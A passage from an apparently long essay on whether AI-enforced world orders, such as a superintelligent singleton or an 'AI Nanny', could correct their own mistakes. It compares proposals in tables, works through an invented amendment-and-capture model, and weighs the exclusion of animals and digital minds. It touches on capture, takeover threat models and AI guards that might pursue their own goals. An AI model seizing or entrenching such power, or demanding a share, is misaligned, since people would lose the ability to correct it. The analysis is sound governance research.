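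But the moral knowledge a mind starts with is whatever its designers took to be moral knowledge. Asking today's models to be original produces only limited variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling or unexpected metaphors, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. A thousand digital philosophers might likewise write in different styles but all fail to notice that the same victim is being wronged.

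Mixing different kinds of mind may help most where the best minds are least reliable. When Hossain and his co-authors combined six leading models with five small ones, the effective number of independent judges on the 400 pairs rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority of the mixed group was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok. On a harder set of 300 pairs from a collection about safety, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%. That difference is small for 300 pairs, but moral questions are probably more like the harder set. Humans might therefore remain useful critics after AI systems become better at moral argument, as long as humans keep making different mistakes from the AI systems, which is less likely if they learn their opinions from the same models.

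## Whether these orders could correct their own mistakes

Critics can find an error, but someone with the power to act has to correct it. The table compares the main proposals and two real constitutions. Its last three columns show whether people could lawfully correct errors among the inhabitants, in the protected rules and in the enforcer. "Unsettled" means the proposal leaves the procedure open.

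| Order | Enforcer | Main prohibitions | Who may change the protected rules | Inhabitants' errors | Errors in the rules | Enforcer's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacekeeping singleton | A world government or a superintelligent machine | Arms races, races for space, harmful evolution | Perhaps the inhabitants or their representatives | Yes | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Neyman's peacekeeping machine | A superintelligence | War, rival superintelligences, early claims to other stars, extortion | The major powers, by consensus | Yes | If no major power objects | If no major power objects |
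| Nozick's framework | A central authority | Invasion, theft, stopping people from leaving | Nobody | Mostly, by leaving | No | Unsettled |
| Sysop | A superintelligence that controls matter | Violating a person without consent | The machine, if it finds a slip by its makers | Yes | Slips only | Slips only |
| AI Nanny | An AI somewhat smarter than people | Technologies that threaten its goals | Nobody, until a smarter AI takes over within 200 years | Yes | Misreadings only | If the nanny agrees |
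| Drexler's agreement | Each state, with shared verification | Offensive weapons | The parties, jointly | Where rulers allow dissent | If every party gains | No single enforcer |
| Long reflection | Officials with a few worldwide powers | War, grabbing space, irreversible changes to minds | Unsettled | Yes | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Interim world government | The board of an AI project | Rival superintelligences and whatever else the board forbids | Two-thirds of the votes and of the founders, then a renegotiation | Yes | At the renegotiation | While the board needs allies |
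| Germany's Basic Law | Courts, police and an elected government | Parties that try to abolish democracy, amendments to the core | Two-thirds of both chambers, except for the core | Yes | Most | Through elections and new judges |
| Honduras's 1982 constitution | Courts, Congress and the army | A second presidential term, or even proposing one | Two-thirds of Congress, but nobody for the term limit | Yes | Most, but not the term limit | Partly, through elections |

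All these orders prohibit fairly few things and leave people free to argue about most things, although Drexler's agreement would let dictators keep their censors. The inhabitants' errors are the easiest to correct. The enforcer's are the hardest, and they do more harm because its rules apply worldwide, whereas a village that mistreats its children harms a few hundred people.

### Consent, time limits and exit

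Drexler's order would begin with an agreement signed by its parties, and the interim government with one signed by its founders. Goertzel can imagine one party installing his AI nanny without anyone's permission, or the most powerful governments cooperating much more than they do now to install it. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force could be costly and dangerous if its opponents were strong.

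Creating an order by consent is less bloody than conquest, but it doesn't make the rules easier to correct. A conqueror can quickly repeal his own decree, while parties who bargained over a rule may each insist on a veto over changing it. Consent helps more with a bad enforcer, because the parties know what they authorized and can object together when the enforcer does something else.

Nozick wanted his framework to be permanently voluntary, whereas the nanny and the interim board would hand over power after a set time. An end date limits how long an error lasts only if whoever takes over recognizes the error, and an AI that learned its morality from the nanny might not recognize the nanny's mistakes.

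Some of the orders rely on people leaving bad communities, while the long reflection relies mainly on debate. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) examines how Nozick's framework might develop once advanced AI exists. Ramsahoye classifies possible worlds by how well communities preserve their cultures and how easily people and ideas cross their borders. One culture may replace all the others if borders are too open, but closed borders let each community keep its own errors, perhaps with an AI screening every incoming message. He wants borders open enough for migration and moral progress, but strong enough to prevent a hostile takeover.

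Ramsahoye also describes a less obvious failure he calls perpetual pluralism. Many decent communities last indefinitely, but nothing helps people select the morally better ones, so variety never leads to progress. This is a good objection to relying on exit alone, because people have little reason to leave a community that treats them well at somebody else's expense. They would need arguments to see what was wrong with it.

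### A model of amendment and capture

An amendment procedure lets people remove a bad rule, but it also lets them spoil a good one and gives usurpers something to seize. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this trade-off.

Suppose a founding rule has a 70% chance of being right. If nobody can amend it, the chance stays at 70%. If people can amend it, they have a 1% chance each year of correcting it if it is wrong and a 0.25% chance of spoiling it if it is right. After t years, the chance that the rule is right is

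0.8 − 0.1 × e^(−0.0125t)

This figure rises from 70% towards 80%, where corrections (1% of the remaining 20%) balance new mistakes (0.25% of the 80%). If capture is impossible, allowing amendment is better.

Suppose the amendable order also has a 0.1% chance each year of irreversible capture, after which the rule is permanently wrong. Including this risk multiplies the expression by e^(−0.001t), the chance that nobody has captured the order by year t. The table compares the result with two versions of an entrenched rule, one that nobody can capture and one with a 0.05% chance of capture each year.

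| Years after founding | Amendable, no capture | Amendable, 0.1% capture | Entrenched, no capture | Entrenched, 0.05% capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 50 | 74.6% | 71.0% | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| 100 | 77.1% | 69.8% | 70.0% | 66.6% |
| 200 | 79.2% | 64.8% | 70.0% | 63.3% |
| 500 | 80.0% | 48.5% | 70.0% | 54.5% |

With a 0.1% risk of capture, the amendable rule's chance of being right peaks at 71% after about 42 years. An entrenched rule that nobody can capture overtakes it after about 94 years.

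Founders might therefore leave a rule open for 42 years and then entrench it, but with these numbers that would raise the chance by only one percentage point. If people corrected and spoiled rules five times as fast, the chance would reach 76% after about 33 years. So an early period of open debate helps much more if people learn quickly during it, as supporters of the long reflection hope they would.

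However, entrenched rules can also be captured. Honduran judges set aside a term limit that nobody could lawfully amend. If both designs have the same yearly chance of capture, the amendable rule stays ahead forever, because capture shrinks both figures by the same factor. It also stays ahead if the entrenched rule is more likely to be captured. If the entrenched rule is half as likely to be captured, it overtakes the amendable rule after about 257 years. A smaller difference in its favor would eventually have the same effect, but a difference of 0.01 percentage points a year would take more than 1,300 years to outweigh the benefit of amendment.

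Nobody knows whether an order with amendable rules is harder to capture than one with entrenched rules. A usurper can use an amendment procedure to seize power lawfully, but entrenchment gives them more reason to take control of whoever interprets the rules or to overthrow the whole order. Elkins and colleagues found that rigid constitutions were replaced sooner, but they studied countries whose rulers needed soldiers and officials to obey them.

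The timing of the capture risk also matters. Bostrom thinks surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable once it forms. If so, most of the risk might come early. Suppose an amendable order faces a 10% risk of capture at its founding and none afterwards. In the long run, its rule has a 72% chance of being right, which is higher than the chance for an entrenched rule that nobody could ever capture.

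### Which rules to fix

The model's 70% is the founders' actual chance of being right, which they cannot observe. If that chance were 90%, amendment would make the rule worse on average, because the chance would drift down to 80%. People who feel certain therefore have a reason to entrench their rules, but they can be wrong, as many slaveholders who felt certain were.

Some rules deserve more confidence than others. *Living constitutions* (2026) discusses written constitutions that set out the values an AI model should follow. It recommends treating basic commitments to human rights and democracy as relatively fixed, while the public helps revise the more practical provisions over time. Similarly, a singleton could entrench its ban on nuclear attack but leave its definition of a nuclear weapon open to revision.

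This works less well for the rule that protects persons. If the founders make their list of persons permanent, any omissions become permanent too. If they leave the list open to change, a usurper can abolish somebody's rights by removing them from it, without changing the rule.

Goldstein and Salib come closest to asking directly whether a liberal order could keep correcting its own mistakes. They argue that losing parties accept democratic decisions because they expect to get another chance, so every policy is provisional. But they would also entrench some rules once AI systems can vote, so that nobody could win elections by making copies of AI systems. These rules might limit AI systems' total share of the vote or how fast they reproduce, or require new systems to hold randomly varied political views. Their proposals show that an order that relies on elections to correct errors also needs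 rules that elections cannot easily change.

A small fixed core might also grow. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that the world could begin by committing only to minimal moral norms, and that these could lead to much more thorough lock-in later. Officials who enforce a ban on dangerous weapons, for example, may ask for control of factories, then laboratories, then universities. Each request might be reasonable, and the founders would no longer be there to explain what limits they had intended.

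### Critics whom nobody has to answer

Free speech does little for critics if the people in charge can ignore them. In December 1955, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, stopped riding the city's segregated buses. They had made up about three-quarters of the passengers, so the bus company lost most of its income. The boycott lasted 381 days and ended after the US Supreme Court ruled that bus segregation was unconstitutional. The protesters had good arguments, but they also had leverage, because the company needed their fares and the Court could overrule the city.

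An enforcer with its own robots and power stations might not need anyone's fares, labour or military service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others, raises a similar worry, that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. The usual comparison is with oil states. Goldstein and Salib reply that a typical oil state owns the oil and needs few citizens to sell it. If many citizens owned the AI systems, they argue, the government would depend on those citizens for taxes, and the citizens could threaten to shut down production.

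They add that even if one company owned all the AI systems, voters in a democracy could easily make the government seize the company's wealth and share it out. But a government strong enough to do this could probably also seize the machines of citizens who refused to pay tax. Threatening a tax strike would therefore add little to citizens' influence, which would come mainly from their votes.

Goldstein and Salib explain the power of votes with selectorate theory, a model of how leaders stay in office. A dictator needs the support of a few generals and can buy their loyalty with palaces. A president who needs half the electorate can't afford palaces for everyone, so roads, schools and research are a cheaper way to win support. The theory gives good grounds to trust an elected government that controls the enforcer, but no grounds to trust Goertzel's nanny, which would stay in power without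 anyone's vote.

But critics can be wrong, so an order that gave in to all of them would be easy to manipulate. Goldstein and Salib imagine an AI that completes millions of years of moral reflection in an hour and reaches conclusions most people reject. A liberal society would let the AI publish and defend its conclusions but give it no power to impose them. Goldstein and Salib doubt it would persuade many people. Its failure to do so would be a tragedy if it were right, but would keep people safe if it were wrong.

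A better remedy is to guarantee criticism a hearing. In Switzerland, anyone who collects 100,000 signatures within eighteen months can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment. The equivalent for the world's adult population would be roughly 100 million signatures. The campaigners might still lose, but the government could not prevent the vote just by ignoring them. An order with digital inhabitants would need another way to measure support, since their copies could sign too.

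### Victims whom the rules leave out

Swiss women could gain the vote in national elections only if male voters approved it. About two-thirds of the men who voted rejected the change in 1959, and about two-thirds accepted it in 1971. The canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden kept women out of its own elections until the federal court overruled it in 1990. While they were excluded, women could still write, march and argue with their husbands. A caged hen can't do any of these things, and neither can a digital mind whose owner and government regard it as a mere program.

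In Forethought's note on world government, MacAskill and Hadshar point out that neither a coalition of democracies nor a global democracy would represent most beings with moral status, because most of them are future beings, animals or digital minds. They use this to argue that including all countries would gain less than people think. The same fact is also a serious objection to both arrangements, since either could treat all its voters fairly and still be terrible for everyone else.

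Even well-meaning founders would leave something out, because nobody can list everything that matters. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI system, built in 2026, that gives too little weight to digital sentience. By 2050 people recognize the mistake, but the system has become too entrenched to change. In that case, the inhabitants' freedom to point out the error does not help its victims.

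Goldstein and Salib play down this danger. They think the case for liberalism does not depend much on moral progress, since markets serve people's preferences even when the people are selfish. They even suggest that locked-in values might be compatible with the best achievable future, as long as those who hold them take part in well-governed markets. They concede that lock-in is more worrying if welfare is something other than satisfied preferences. But even if welfare is just satisfied preferences, excluded beings are a problem for their view. A hen prefers not to live in a cage, but she has no money, so her preference affects the price of eggs only if some human pays for it.

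Outsiders have sometimes succeeded in speaking up for such victims. In 1822 the British Parliament made it a crime to treat cattle cruelly, although the animals had no political power of their own. Yet people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, many of them after short lives in crowded sheds. Advocates seem to do best when the reform requires other people to give up little.

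An order could give excluded beings representatives. Since 2017, New Zealand law has treated the Whanganui River as a legal person. Two guardians speak for it, one chosen by Māori tribes with interests in the river and one by the government. A guardian could speak for hens or digital minds in the same way, but someone would first have to decide that they needed one.

The founders could therefore make it fairly easy to add beings to the list of the protected and very hard to remove them. Protecting a program that felt nothing would waste some computing power, but a program that could suffer, if left unprotected, might suffer for as long as the order lasted. Added beings would have to receive protection but not the right to vote, so that nobody could add them to win elections.

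If AI systems have interests that matter morally, permanently limiting their votes could become one of the entrenched injustices that a liberal singleton ought to avoid. Goldstein and Salib say that the best rule depends partly on whether AI systems have welfare that matters. While this remains unknown, founders would do better to give any such limit an end date.

### Reform without crises

Many great reforms followed wars or the threat of revolution. German women won the vote in November 1918, as the empire collapsed. West Germany adopted the Basic Law after Germany's total defeat in the Second World War. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations, the two most ambitious attempts at a limited world government, both grew out of world wars. A singleton that kept the peace for a thousand years would prevent such shocks.

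Goldstein and Salib describe a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that helps explain why frightened elites share power. In the model, a rich minority rules a poor majority that could win a revolt only in an unusual year, such as one after a lost war. In that year the rich promise higher taxes on themselves and more help for the poor. The poor know that the rich can break the promise once the danger has passed, so they may revolt anyway. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because they can then keep setting taxes in quiet years too.

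If nobody could ever revolt, the rich would have no need to make this bargain. Goldstein and Salib reply that technology may give ordinary people more powerful weapons, so rulers may have more to fear. They also suggest that AI systems guarding the rulers might have their own goals and demand a share. But both replies are weakest if a peacekeeping singleton succeeds, because it would keep those weapons from ordinary people, and its founders would have tried hard to build an AI that demands nothing.

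Natural and economic disasters could still discredit a bad rule. But in his essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects advanced technology to let people predict and manage almost any environmental danger, and to help leaders avoid losing power through mistakes. An order that handled every emergency well might look so competent that few people listened to its critics.

People don't learn well from crises, though, because when they are afraid they often accept whatever plan is ready, even if it may be terrible. In June 1918 the American socialist Eugene Debs gave a speech against the war, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. In 1933 Hitler's government used a fire at the German parliament as an excuse to suspend civil liberties.

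Reforms also happen in quiet times. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, after almost a quarter of its adult women of European descent had signed a petition. Nobody had invaded the country or threatened to overthrow its government. But its politicians faced competitive elections, and Parliament could change the law by a simple majority. A lasting peace would be most dangerous in an order with neither. Such an order could still schedule regular reviews, but the review of the UN Charter never took place, which suggests that scheduled reviews work only if the strongest party would lose something by skipping them.

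### A world without an enforcer

A fair comparison also has to count the irreversible errors that people could make without an enforcer. If a race between states ended in extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. If that risk stayed the same every century, civilization would have a 16% chance of surviving a thousand years with its future intact. Under an order that prevented every such catastrophe but had a 0.1% yearly chance of irreversible capture, the chance would be 37%.

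But an enforcer would not prevent every catastrophe. Ord attributed the largest part of the risk, about one in ten, to AI that does not share human aims, and building a singleton around an AI would mean taking much of that risk. Removing all the other dangers would lower the risk by about 0.08 percentage points a year. If permanent capture is as bad as extinction, an enforcer with a 0.1% yearly chance of capture would do slightly more harm than good. The comparison depends on differences that nobody can measure yet.

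A world of many states has the outside correctives that Bostrom listed, such as rivals and places to flee to, but it can get stuck too. The online question *Are competing nation states already in lock in* raises the argument, without endorsing it, that the world is already locked in because countries compete for resources and power and none can safely stop. On this view, a world government might free people from one kind of lock-in while exposing them to another. The argument applies best to choices about weapons. Competition hasn't stopped countries from abolishing slavery or giving women the vote.

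Borders could also freeze without any enforcer if defence remained much easier than attack, as MacAskill points out in the same Forethought essay. A cruel government could then survive as long as a kind one, and no central authority would protect its people's right to leave.

Goldstein and Salib prefer a loose federation. Communities on many planets would govern themselves. Rules that covered more communities would be weaker, and the widest agreements would secure little more than peaceful relations. Most errors would stay local, and people elsewhere could learn from them. But preventing an arms race between planets would require strong rules at the widest level, where the federation's rules would be weakest. If one planet could build a weapon that destroyed all the others, the federation would have to give its central body more power or hope that nobody built it.

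Goldstein and Salib also doubt that people who already live with many centres of power would agree to create a dominant one. But they might agree out of fear. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that major powers could accept stronger global governance to manage very rapid technological change and prevent races. Governments would then be writing a global constitution with little time to design an amendment procedure and strong reason to leave it out.
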